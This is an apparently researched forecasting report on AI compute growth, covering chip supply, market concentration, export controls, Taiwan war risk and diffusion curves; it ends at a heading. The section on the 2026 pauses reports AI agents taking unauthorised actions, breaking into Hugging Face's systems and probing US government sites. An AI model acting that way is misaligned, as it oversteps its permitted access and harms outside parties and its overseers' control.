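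Cottier and colleagues found that electricity is only 2% to 6% of the cost of developing a frontier model, so developers could afford to pay much more for it. Getting enough of it to one place in time is harder, since few power stations in the world produce 10 gigawatts. Developers can partly avoid this problem by splitting a training run between several data centres, as Google reported doing for Gemini Ultra, or by building their own gas or solar plants.

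The shortages of advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025 show that one component can limit the whole supply of AI chips. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, planned to spend up to $56 billion on capacity in 2026, and that its customers still wanted more. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the chips available for training by 2030 would equal between 20 million and 400 million H100s. Even the low end would allow a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP, but the twentyfold range is wide enough that the trend could easily change.

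Larger projects also take longer. Buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, building a large data centre one to three years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Epoch AI estimated that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time between planning and use. Using spending figures from mid-2025, it calculated that a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035, rather than around 2030 as the existing trend implied.

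Analysts have expected a slowdown before. An earlier report by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, argued that AI progress would have to rely less on growth in compute. So far the biggest developers have not slowed down. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold in 2025, and its president testified that the company would triple its spending on compute in 2026. This growth doesn't refute the argument about construction times, which mostly concerns later years.

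Training sets for language models have grown by a factor of 2.7 a year. In its 2030 report, Epoch AI estimates that there are between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ tokens of public text written by people (a token is a word or part of a word), and that developers could use all of it before 2030. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* argues that the shortage may come sooner, because models that activate only a small part of themselves for each token may need far more text for their size. It calculates that a model trained with 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP would need 400 trillion tokens, more than the roughly 240 trillion in Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. But developers can train on the same text about five times with little loss, which would reduce the need to 80 trillion tokens of distinct text. They can also train on images, video or text generated by AI models. Nobody knows how far generated text can replace human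 text, though it works well where a computer can check the answers, as in programming.

Worldwide capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Once it does, they will need to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to keep expanding, so growth will depend more on the expectations of lenders and shareholders. Revenue growth has so far supported optimism. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026.

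### Why frontier training cannot outgrow chip supply for ever

Training compute has grown by a factor of 5 a year, while new chip capacity grows by a factor of 2.5. Both rates can continue for a while because a single frontier run started from a small share of the total, about 2.5% of installed capacity in Epoch AI's 2030 report. If runs stop getting longer and the two rates continue, that share doubles every year. It reaches 20% after three years and 80% after five, and soon afterwards one training run would need every AI chip in the world. Before then, either growth in training compute has to slow or chip production has to speed up.

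The same limit applies to all the compute that leading developers use, including what they need to serve customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a scenario in which two leading developers start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows fourfold a year while the world total grows threefold. They would hold about 80% within five years. If the total grew only 2.6-fold a year, as it did in the year to late 2026, they would reach that share in a little over three years.

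After that, the developers could keep growing fourfold only if the whole industry did. Even with better chips, this would mean more than doubling capital spending every year from a base of about $1 trillion, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A forecaster who extends the fivefold trend into the 2030s is therefore also predicting much faster economic growth. If the trend slowed, AI would still progress, because even level spending would keep adding chips for years and researchers could still find better ways to use them.

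## Can a trend be trusted when a few companies produce it?

Separate accidents cancel out and steady a total, but they cancel less when a few large buyers make up most of that total. The economist Xavier Gabaix calculated how much less for whole economies in *The Granular Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* (2011), and the same arithmetic applies to AI compute.

### The granular argument

Suppose each company's growth differs from its expected rate by a random shock with standard deviation σ, and the shocks are independent. A company with a tenth of the total adds a tenth of its own shock to the total's growth. The variances of independent shocks add up, so the variance of the total is σ² multiplied by H, the sum of the companies' squared shares. The standard deviation of the total's growth is therefore:

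σ√H

If N companies are the same size, H is 1/N. With σ at 30%, company shocks move the total by about 1% when there are a thousand equal companies and by about 13% when there are five.

National economies are less like the thousand companies than economists often assumed, because real firms are very unequal in size. Gabaix calculates that a million equal firms, each with a volatility of 12%, would move American output by only 0.012% a year, far too little to matter. With the actual shares of American firms in 2008, the same calculation gives 0.63%. Shocks specific to the 100 largest firms appear to explain about a third of the variation in American growth. Smaller economies can depend even more on one company. Nokia contributed 1.6 percentage points to Finland's growth in 2000. Di Giovanni and Levchenko (2012) found that shocks to large firms help explain why small countries have more volatile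 economies than large ones.

How far a trend can be trusted depends on how many independent decision-makers produce it. Gabaix points out that if Walmart doubles its number of supermarkets, it does not become any steadier in percentage terms, because the new shops are exposed to the same company-wide shocks as the old ones, including the chief executive's decisions. Similarly, twenty data centres that depend on one company's budget count as one decision-maker.

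### When companies move together

The formula changes if companies' shocks are correlated. Suppose every pair has the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 if their shocks are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the total's growth is then:

σ²[ρ + (1−ρ)H]

Only the second term depends on H. However many companies there are, the variance cannot fall below ρσ². With σ still at 30%, the standard deviation of the total is:

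| Correlation between companies | Five equal companies | A thousand equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 23% | 21% |

If the correlation between companies is 0.5, a trend produced by a thousand of them is hardly more reliable than one produced by five. Even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the benefit of having many companies. Forecasters should therefore worry more about what AI companies have in common than about how few there are.

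Most of these companies depend on TSMC for advanced chips and on the same few makers of high-bandwidth memory. *The Network Origins of Aggregate Fluctuations* shows how a shock to one sector can spread to its customers and then to their customers. The effect on the whole economy is large only if some sectors are much more important as suppliers than others, and chipmaking is clearly one of the important ones.

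AI companies also depend on the same investors. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and within weeks the price briefly fell below the initial $83, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). If investors lost confidence in AI generally, every developer would find it harder to pay for chips.

Imitation is another common cause. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that rivals become interested in a safety practice once a few recruits say they chose Anthropic because of it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic's example also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI. If both are right, companies copy each other when they speed up as well as when they adopt safety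 practices.

### Who owns and uses AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that five companies held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, including about a quarter of the total held by Google and roughly a tenth by Meta. If the other three (Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle) had equal shares and many small owners held the rest, H (the sum of the squared shares) would be about 0.12, the same as for eight or nine equal companies. If each owner's compute had a volatility of 30%, with no correlation between owners, the total would vary by about 10%.

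The companies that own the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute, while Google rents out much of what it owns. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, which it calls tentative, are:

| Company | Compute, in H100 equivalents | Source or use |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 5 million | Owned; probably a little under half goes to its frontier lab, Google DeepMind |
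| Meta | 2.3 million | Owned; perhaps half goes to frontier AI and much of the rest to choosing posts and advertisements |
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Mostly rented |
| Anthropic | At least 1 million | Mostly rented, largely from Amazon and Google |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | Mostly its own data centres in Memphis |

The figures for Google and Meta include chips that were not yet running. Epoch AI puts the compute in operation worldwide at 12 to 16 million H100 equivalents, depending on how long buyers take to install their chips. OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of that compute, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20%. The five leading developers, which also include xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half.

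The compute that the leading developers don't use probably serves smaller AI companies, models that anyone can download, recommendation systems, and work such as image generation and biology. This wide range of uses makes total compute use steadier than the leading developers' use. If a developer with a tenth of the world's compute halved its use and nobody else used the freed capacity, the total would fall by 5%.

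That protection may not last. OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026, from a reported $16 billion to $50 billion. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 alone, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. In the scenario where two developers' combined share rises from 20% to 80% in five years, their individual shocks alone would move the world total by about 17%, up from 4%, if the two are the same size and their shocks are independent. A forecast of the world's compute use would then depend largely on those two companies' plans.

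### The pauses of 2026

In 2026, both of these companies paused some of their training. Anthropic disclosed in July that its AI agents had taken unauthorised actions in three incidents. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company then suspended its riskier reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for several weeks. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks that summer after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, during an internal test, according to Fortune (2026).

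OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*). Bernard Condon (2026) of the Associated Press wrote that the company expected to have to pause again (*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In November, Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

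If training compute grows fivefold a year, a twelve-day delay leaves a company about 5% below its previous path, and a six-week delay leaves it about 17% below. Growth then continues at the old rate unless the delays repeat. If a company trained one new generation of models a year and each took an extra six weeks, growth would fall from a factor of 5 a year to about 4.2. After three years, the company would be using about 40% less training compute than the old trend implied. Forecasters could easily miss this structural break at first, because 4.2 is within the current trend's 90% interval of 4 to 6.

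These pauses affect chip sales less, because a company that stops training can use the same chips to serve customers. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI was so short of compute that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, so it had plenty of customers waiting to use any chips freed from training.

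The record for the largest training run is a maximum rather than a sum, so if one company pauses, a rival can still set the next record. Suppose each of five companies has a 20% chance of pausing for a whole year. The chance that all five pause in the same year is about 1 in 3,000 if their decisions are independent, but 1 in 5 if one common cause determines all five decisions.

The events of 2026 give some reason to doubt that the companies' decisions are independent. In August, the two leading developers seemed to be taking different approaches. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that OpenAI had adopted new safety practices, while Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed its planned safeguards. Two weeks later, Anthropic revealed that it had already suspended some training. Both companies had been responding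 to similar incidents with their agents. But two companies over a few months provide too little data to estimate a correlation, and the pauses were short and mostly partial.

### Proposals for a common pace

An agreement between companies could have a larger effect. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. The media scholar Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), says that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favourably. Karpf objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it.

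In November, Amodei set out principles for legislation, including a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself and measures to pace frontier development more generally. The speed limit would make companies wait before using a new frontier model to help develop more capable ones. The Straits Times reports that Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days but that Anthropic adopted only 14 for itself, though it may lengthen the wait later. Amodei still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

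The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day wait far too little. He imagines that six more generations of models separate a self-improving AI from a dangerous level of ability, in which case the waits would add up to only 12 weeks. The effect on compute could be smaller still, because the commitment lets Anthropic start its next training run and sell access to the new model during the wait.

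OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company argues that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors, which is a reason to expect voluntary pauses to be short. A binding rule could last much longer, and it would apply to every company at once, so having more companies would not protect the trend.

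Whether such a rule will come into force is an event-like question. In September, President Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But a rule that capped growth at a published rate could make the trend easier to forecast while companies obeyed it.

### Why the total may be steadier than its parts

Competition can also make companies' shocks offset one another. In 2026, xAI rented Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data centre, which had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. The deal greatly changed how much compute each company could use, but not the world total.

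This kind of replacement is a negative correlation in the formula. With five equal companies and a correlation of −0.1, the total varies by about 10% instead of 13%. At −0.25, the lowest value possible for five companies, the total does not vary at all. A sold-out chip market comes close to this extreme. If factories are producing all they can and other buyers are waiting, one company's cancelled order goes to someone else. The market in early 2026 was tight enough for this to be plausible. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips had risen by about 30% that year.

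Long contracts also limit how quickly companies can change their plans. In April 2026, Anthropic agreed to multi-gigawatt expansions with Amazon and Google, which will supply the capacity over several years. Spending under such contracts is easier to predict than spending that a chief executive can reconsider every month. Growth at a single company can also be quite regular. The power capacity of OpenAI's data centres rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 0.6 a year later and 1.9 a year after that, roughly tripling each time. Anthropic's quarterly spending was less even, at about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and due to double in the second.

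Replacement and contracts are good reasons to trust a forecast of total compute for the next year or two, but weaker reasons to trust one for five years ahead. Another buyer will take a cancelled order only while demand exceeds supply, and a contract is reliable only if the customer can pay. If AI revenue disappointed everywhere, all the buyers would want to cut back together. Their spending would then be positively correlated, so one company's purchases would no longer offset another's cuts.

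### Data that could settle the question

Gabaix measures how much individual companies matter with what he calls the granular residual. To calculate it, forecasters subtract the large companies' average growth from each one's growth, multiply the difference by that company's share of the total in the previous period, and add up the results. A company with a 25% share that grows 40 percentage points faster than average contributes 10 points. If the residual explains most of the variation in the growth of total compute, forecasters should study individual companies' plans; if it explains little, they should focus more on chip supply, financing and customer demand.

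The calculation would need several years of quarterly figures for each large company's compute. OpenAI has published only three year-end figures for its power capacity, and Google and Meta do not say exactly how much of their compute goes to frontier AI. Records of what happens after a company pauses would also help. Rivals are replacing that company if they expand their training and the rental price of chips holds steady, but they are responding to a common cause if they cut back too and the price falls. The cancellation terms of the largest computing contracts would show how much of the promised spending is fixed, which matters most for forecasts beyond the next year or two.

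## What could war, export controls and shortages do to the compute trend?

Records of AI compute cover a few years in which no war closed Taiwan's chip factories, so error ranges based on them leave that risk out. To include it, a forecaster has to estimate how likely such a shock is and how growth would continue afterwards.

### Dips, level drops and slower growth

A shock can affect chip output in three ways. In a dip, output falls and then returns to its old path, as it might after a long power cut. In a level drop, growth resumes at the old rate from a lower starting point, so output stays below the old path by a constant percentage. In a slope change, the growth rate changes.

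Suppose the world makes 100 units of AI compute this year and output normally grows by a factor of 2.5 a year. Suppose also that the dip and the level drop would each leave next year's output 60% below the trend, while the slope change would lower the growth factor from 2.5 to 2.

| Year | No shock | Dip | Level drop | Slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | 625 | 625 | 250 | 400 |
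| 3 | 1,563 | 1,563 | 625 | 800 |
| 4 | 3,906 | 3,906 | 1,563 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 9,766 | 9,766 | 3,906 | 3,200 |

The dip and the level drop look identical in the first year, but over the five years the dip reduces total output by less than 1% and the level drop reduces it by 60%. A forecaster can't tell from output figures alone which one has begun, so checking whether the factories are still standing is more useful. Slower growth reduces output by less than the level drop does in each of the first four years, but by more in the fifth.

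The 60% level drop costs exactly one year of progress, because 0.4 × 2.5 = 1. If output falls by a fraction d and then grows by a factor g each year, the delay in years is:

ln(1/(1−d)) / ln g

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a 20% fall delays the trend by about three months and a 90% fall by about two and a half years. This assumes that growth resumes immediately. Each year of rebuilding without growth adds a year to the delay.

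Suppose there is a 3% chance each year of a 60% level drop. The chance of at least one within five years is 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14%. Suppose also that, without that risk, the median forecast for output in five years is 98 times today's, with a 90% range of 50 to 190 times. Adding the risk lowers the median only to 90 times, a loss of about one month's growth, but it raises the chance that output ends up below 50 times today's level from 5% to 15%.

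### Floods and shortages

The 2011 floods in Thailand are a good example of a supply shock. Thailand made roughly 40% of the world's hard drives, and in October the water reached several factories. Worldwide shipments fell from about 175 million drives in the third quarter to about 125 million in the fourth, and average prices rose by more than a quarter. Shipments had mostly recovered by mid-2012, though prices took longer.

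Yet annual shipments never returned to their 2010 peak, mainly because people were buying fewer personal computers and flash memory was replacing hard drives. Both would have happened without the floods, but someone who looked only at the yearly totals might conclude that the floods had caused a permanent level drop.

The chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 was a different kind of shock, because sales grew throughout it. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows*, a summary of customs data, puts world imports of processor and controller chips at $263 billion in 2020, $327 billion in 2021 and $356 billion in 2022. Imports then fell 15% in 2023 as buyers used up their stocks. These figures include price rises and count some re-exported chips twice, so they overstate the growth in the number of chips. But they fit the usual account of the shortage, in which demand rose faster than factories could expand.

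A chip shortage like the one during the pandemic mainly affects who gets the chips. Carmakers had cancelled orders early in the pandemic, and when demand returned, other customers had taken their place at the factories. AI developers did much better, and the compute used to train frontier language models kept growing with no obvious pause.

### Energy, helium and memory in 2026

The United States and Israel began a war against Iran at the end of February 2026, and the war tested the supply chain again. It largely closed the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026), written in April, estimates that the closure disrupted 20% of the world's supply of liquefied natural gas and raised gas prices in Europe and Asia by about 70%. Taiwan and South Korea, which make most of the world's AI chips and much of their memory,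 get 30% to 40% of their electricity from gas.

Epoch AI nevertheless thought that even a long closure was unlikely to interrupt AI chip production, because chipmakers can outbid almost everyone else. TSMC's electricity cost about $3 billion in 2024, less than 3% of its revenue. Epoch AI estimated that power prices would have to rise well over tenfold to threaten TSMC's factories. In a severe shortage, the governments of Taiwan and South Korea would probably also cut off other businesses before chipmakers.

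Helium was a greater worry, since chipmakers use it to cool silicon wafers and the Gulf supplies about a third of the world's total. Manara Magazine's *Silicon Casualties* (2026) reports that helium prices doubled after attacks on Qatar's Ras Laffan plant in March, and that the disruption spread to bromine and sulphuric acid, which chipmakers also need. Axios' *Supply chain cracks constrain AI boom* (2026) also described the war as a threat to chipmakers' supplies. But helium is a minor input for AI chipmakers, so a doubled price matters much less to them than to hospitals that need it for scanners. South Korea said in the spring that it had enough helium to last through June, and its two big memory makers, SK Hynix and Samsung, were arranging more from the United States.

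Later data fit Epoch AI's forecast. The world's AI computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to November 2026, slightly faster than the trend in chip sales. Growth might have been even faster without the war, but any loss was too small to notice in the data.

Chips were still scarce, mainly because demand was strong. In May, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), a Washington think tank, described an AI chip shortage in the United States and recommended tighter controls on high-bandwidth memory to keep scarce supplies from unauthorised buyers.

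The war could also slow AI by reducing investment. Epoch AI thought the loss of Gulf funding could matter more than any damage to data centres in the region. Gulf investors were putting tens of billions of dollars a year into AI, but this was only a small share of total capital spending on it.

### Export controls since 2022

American export controls have changed direction several times:

- **October 2022.** The Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. It tightened the rules a year later.
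- **April 2025.** It began to require licences for the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. It lifted that restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip itself.
- **January 2026.** The department eased its policy on the more powerful H200. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences with a case-by-case review.
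- **May 2026.** Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated that companies with headquarters in China need licences even for their operations abroad. The requirement dated from 2023, but enforcement had lapsed. An industry source quoted in The Jakarta Post's *US to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms outside China* (2026) estimated that hundreds of thousands of chips had gone through the gap.
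- **November 2026.** New rules required licences to ship advanced chips to several countries in Southeast Asia.

The export controls have changed where China gets its chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that Chinese developers prefer to train their models on Western chips when they can get them, because the software for Chinese chips has many bugs and poor documentation. But after the 2025 restrictions on the H20, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power, at least on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.

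The effect on the amount of compute is harder to measure, partly because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Court cases and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, and the estimate of the rest depends heavily on a guess about how much smuggling goes undetected. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000, with a range that mostly overlaps Epoch AI's.

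Epoch AI's middle estimate would be about a third of China's compute and 3% of the world's, which implies that China had roughly 2 million H100 equivalents, or 9% of the world total. A separate count in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, based largely on customs records, gives a similar figure, with about 10% of the world's AI compute since 2022 ending up in China and 72% in the United States.

Prices give some idea of what the export controls cost China, though nobody can observe how much it would have bought without them. China spent almost $18 billion on H20s with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s. That is about $82,000 per H100 equivalent, nearly three times what an H100 cost elsewhere in 2024. The comparison exaggerates the penalty for companies that run models rather than train them, because the H20 has fast memory, which matters more for running models.

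For buyers of smuggled chips, export controls work like a drop in the level of the compute trend. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Chip performance per dollar normally improves by a factor of 1.49 a year, so a buyer who pays that premium gets about as much compute per dollar as an ordinary buyer got 1 to 1.7 years earlier.

Export controls also limit how fast China can increase its own chip production. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make chips equivalent to 880,000 H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. The main obstacle is getting enough high-bandwidth memory. Huawei has relied on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory, and if it had only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay near 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

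A single US licensing decision could give China more computing power than several years of its own chip production. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that if the United States exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. The H200 has the same rated speed as the H100, so those chips would also more than double China's compute at the end of 2025. China's compute is measured, but decisions in Washington and Beijing make it much less trend-like than the world total.

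### Why the world total can survive a ban

An export ban changes who may buy chips without reducing the number TSMC can make. As long as other customers are waiting, chips meant for one country go to another. Nvidia's official exports to China largely stopped after April 2025, yet Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that the world installed 2.7 times as much new compute that year as in 2024.

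CNAS argues that every chip sold to China is one fewer for American companies and their allies. That is true only while chips are scarce. Even then, chips withheld from China take time to add compute elsewhere if their new buyers have no data centre with enough power.

Controls on memory and chipmaking equipment do reduce production, but so far the loss is probably small compared with the world total. If Huawei could have made five times as many chips in 2026 without the controls, the missing output would equal about 15% of Nvidia's, which is about two months' growth at the trend rate.

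The latest restrictions are a useful test of how export controls affect the compute trend. On 26 November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. It was unclear whether the halt would be temporary, according to Reuters' account in Business Standard, *Nvidia halts shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries* (2026). Cloud companies have 90 days to obtain licences, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*.

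Financial accounts can make the four countries look more important than they are. Fortune (2025) reported that customers billed in Singapore generated about 18% of Nvidia's revenue, but shipments to Singapore generated only 1% to 2%. Customs data give a better upper limit on the four countries' share. If 72% of the world's compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, all other countries together have received about 18%. Even if all of those countries stopped receiving chips and nobody else bought those chips, the world would lose less than three months' growth in compute.

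Some chips sent to Southeast Asia were also going on to China. Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling. Nvidia had already begun to check its Asian customers more strictly, and more than half of them lost their approval, according to The Standard's *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. The halt could therefore reduce China's supply by more than the official trade figures suggest, while other buyers take the chips.

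### Dependence on Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would be far more serious, because it could stop the chips from being made. TSMC's factories in Taiwan make and package nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. Other countries could not quickly replace them, since a new chip factory takes four to five years to build.

The effect would depend on what happened to Taiwan's chip factories. A blockade could shut them down without damaging them, because Taiwan imports its natural gas by sea. A blockade that ended after a few months might cause a dip. An invasion that destroyed the factories or drove away their engineers would cause a level drop and years of rebuilding. If a war removed 90% of the world's output and growth took four years to resume, production would end up about six and a half years behind its old path. Data centres could keep using the chips they already had, so total compute in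 use would stop growing long before it fell much.

Published estimates mostly describe the damage to the economy. In February 2026, Bloomberg Economics modelled five scenarios for Taiwan, from war to rapprochement. The worst, a war between the United States and China, would cost about $10.6 trillion in its first year, or 9.6% of world output, according to Insurance Journal (2026). A loss on that scale would make it harder to pay for new factories elsewhere. RAND's *Supply Chain Interdependence and Geopolitical Vulnerability* describes an exercise in which American officials and industry representatives looked for ways to cope with the loss of Taiwan's chips. They found that there were generally no good options in the short term.

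China would suffer too. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply shocks as the US economy. RAND's study suggests that this kind of US advantage could help deter an attack, though it would matter less to a government willing to accept heavy economic losses to gain Taiwan.

Estimates of the likelihood of war are much less reliable. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed 447 experts in late 2025, and 70% agreed that China would try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, up from 65% a year earlier and 50% the year before that. Bloomberg Economics wrote in February 2026 that war did not appear imminent, but it was not looking ten years ahead.

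The survey's 70% is the share of experts who agreed with a statement, not a 70% chance. If every expert thought the chance was 55%, all of them might agree that China would try to take Taiwan. The respondents also came from the Atlantic Council's network, and about half were American. An attempt might not stop Taiwan's chip production for long.

The table shows how much the compute forecast would change if the true chance were that high. It uses the earlier example, in which a shock cuts output by 60% and growth then resumes. It assumes that the risk is the same every year and that at most one shock occurs.

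| Chance of a shock within ten years | Yearly chance | Chance within five years | Middle forecast of output in five years | Chance that output is below 50 times today's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 98 times today's | 5% |
| 26% | 3% | 14% | 90 times | 15% |
| 50% | 6.7% | 29% | 80 times | 25% |
| 70% | 11.3% | 45% | 66 times | 36% |

If the yearly chance of the shock is 3%, the median forecast would still be about 90 times today's output even if the shock stopped production completely, because the median depends mainly on how likely the shock is. The average and the worst outcomes would change much more. If the yearly chance is 11.3%, the median falls by a third even with the milder shock, so a forecaster who believed in a chance that high could not treat war as a remote exception to the trend.

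## Can the spread of AI be forecast with diffusion curves?

Chip output can keep multiplying for years, but the number of people who use AI cannot exceed the world's population. Growth in users must eventually slow, and a forecaster who extends the past rate will miss the slowdown. Diffusion curves can be used to estimate when it will come. They describe how a new product spreads through a population, slowly while few people have it, quickly once users are common, and slowly again when few non-users remain. On a chart, the share of people who have adopted the product forms an S over time.

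### The logistic curve and the Bass model

The simplest diffusion curve is the logistic. If F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted, its growth rate is:

dF/dt = qF(1 − F)

Growth depends on how many people already use the product and can spread it (F), how many have yet to adopt it (1 − F), and how strongly people imitate one another (q). It is fastest at the midpoint, when half the eventual adopters have joined. But the logistic cannot explain where the first users come from, because growth is zero when F is zero. In 1969 Frank Bass solved this by adding a term, p, for people who adopt without any prompting from other users:

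dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

To get the number of users, a forecaster multiplies F by the ceiling, m, which is the number of people who will ever adopt.

Suppose m is 100 million, p is 0.02 a year and q is 0.4. In the first year there is nobody to imitate, so 2 million people adopt unprompted. In the second year the remaining 98 million adopt at a rate of 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.028, which adds 2.7 million. Repeating the calculation gives these figures, in millions:

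| Year | New users without prompting | New users by imitation | Total at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 8.5 |
| 5 | 1.7 | 4.6 | 19.8 |
| 7 | 1.4 | 8.0 | 37.2 |
| 9 | 1.0 | 10.0 | 58.8 |
| 11 | 0.6 | 8.5 | 78.4 |
| 13 | 0.3 | 4.9 | 90.8 |
| 15 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 96.6 |

Growth peaks in the ninth year, when imitation brings in nine out of ten new users. Langrené, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion*, give the exact time of the peak as ln(q/p)/(p + q), which here is 7.1 years. The peak comes later in the yearly calculation because new users influence nobody until the following year.

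The S-curve describes products that succeed. Langrené and colleagues mention the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, which was more comfortable than the standard layout but never caught on.

### Why early data cannot fix the ceiling

*Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, treats the peak and the saturation point as the crucial forecasts for strategy, but early data are least informative about these two points.

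On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate of users is q(1 − F), where q is the initial rate and F is the fraction of the ceiling reached. When a product has 100 million users, its growth rate has fallen to 90% of the initial rate if the ceiling is 1 billion, and to 97% if the ceiling is 3 billion. Ordinary noise can easily hide that difference. At 500 million users, the growth rate has fallen to 50% or 83% of the initial rate, so the two ceilings are much easier to tell apart.

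ChatGPT is a good test. OpenAI reported 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. A logistic curve has three unknowns (the ceiling, the speed and the date of the midpoint), so two figures are compatible with any ceiling above 800 million. The table shows what a forecaster in October 2025 would have predicted with two different ceilings, in billions of weekly users:

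| Date | Ceiling of 1.5 billion | Ceiling of 4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| October 2025 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| September 2026 | 1.24 | 1.78 |
| September 2027 | 1.43 | 2.90 |
| September 2030 | 1.50 | 3.96 |

In September 2026 OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users, so the lower ceiling was far more accurate. That total may include people who use only the company's other products.

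With three figures, a forecaster can solve for the ceiling. The logistic curve that passes through all of them levels off at 1.42 billion users. But other S-curves fit just as well. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) names the logistic and the Gompertz as the two most common in technology forecasting. The Gompertz curve is steepest earlier, at 37% of its ceiling, and then slows more gradually. It also passes exactly through the three ChatGPT figures, but its ceiling is 1.92 billion. For September 2027, the logistic curve predicts 1.36 billion users and the Gompertz 1.50 billion. For September 2030, the predictions are 1.42 billion and 1.85 billion.

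Small errors in the data also affect the estimated ceilings. If the comparable figure for September 2026 were 1.1 billion, the logistic ceiling would fall to 1.22 billion. Both ceilings are inferred from the shape of a curve, since no slowdown in OpenAI's absolute growth has yet been observed. The company added about 365 million weekly users a year between the first two reports and about 410 million a year between the last two.

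### How fitted curves have performed

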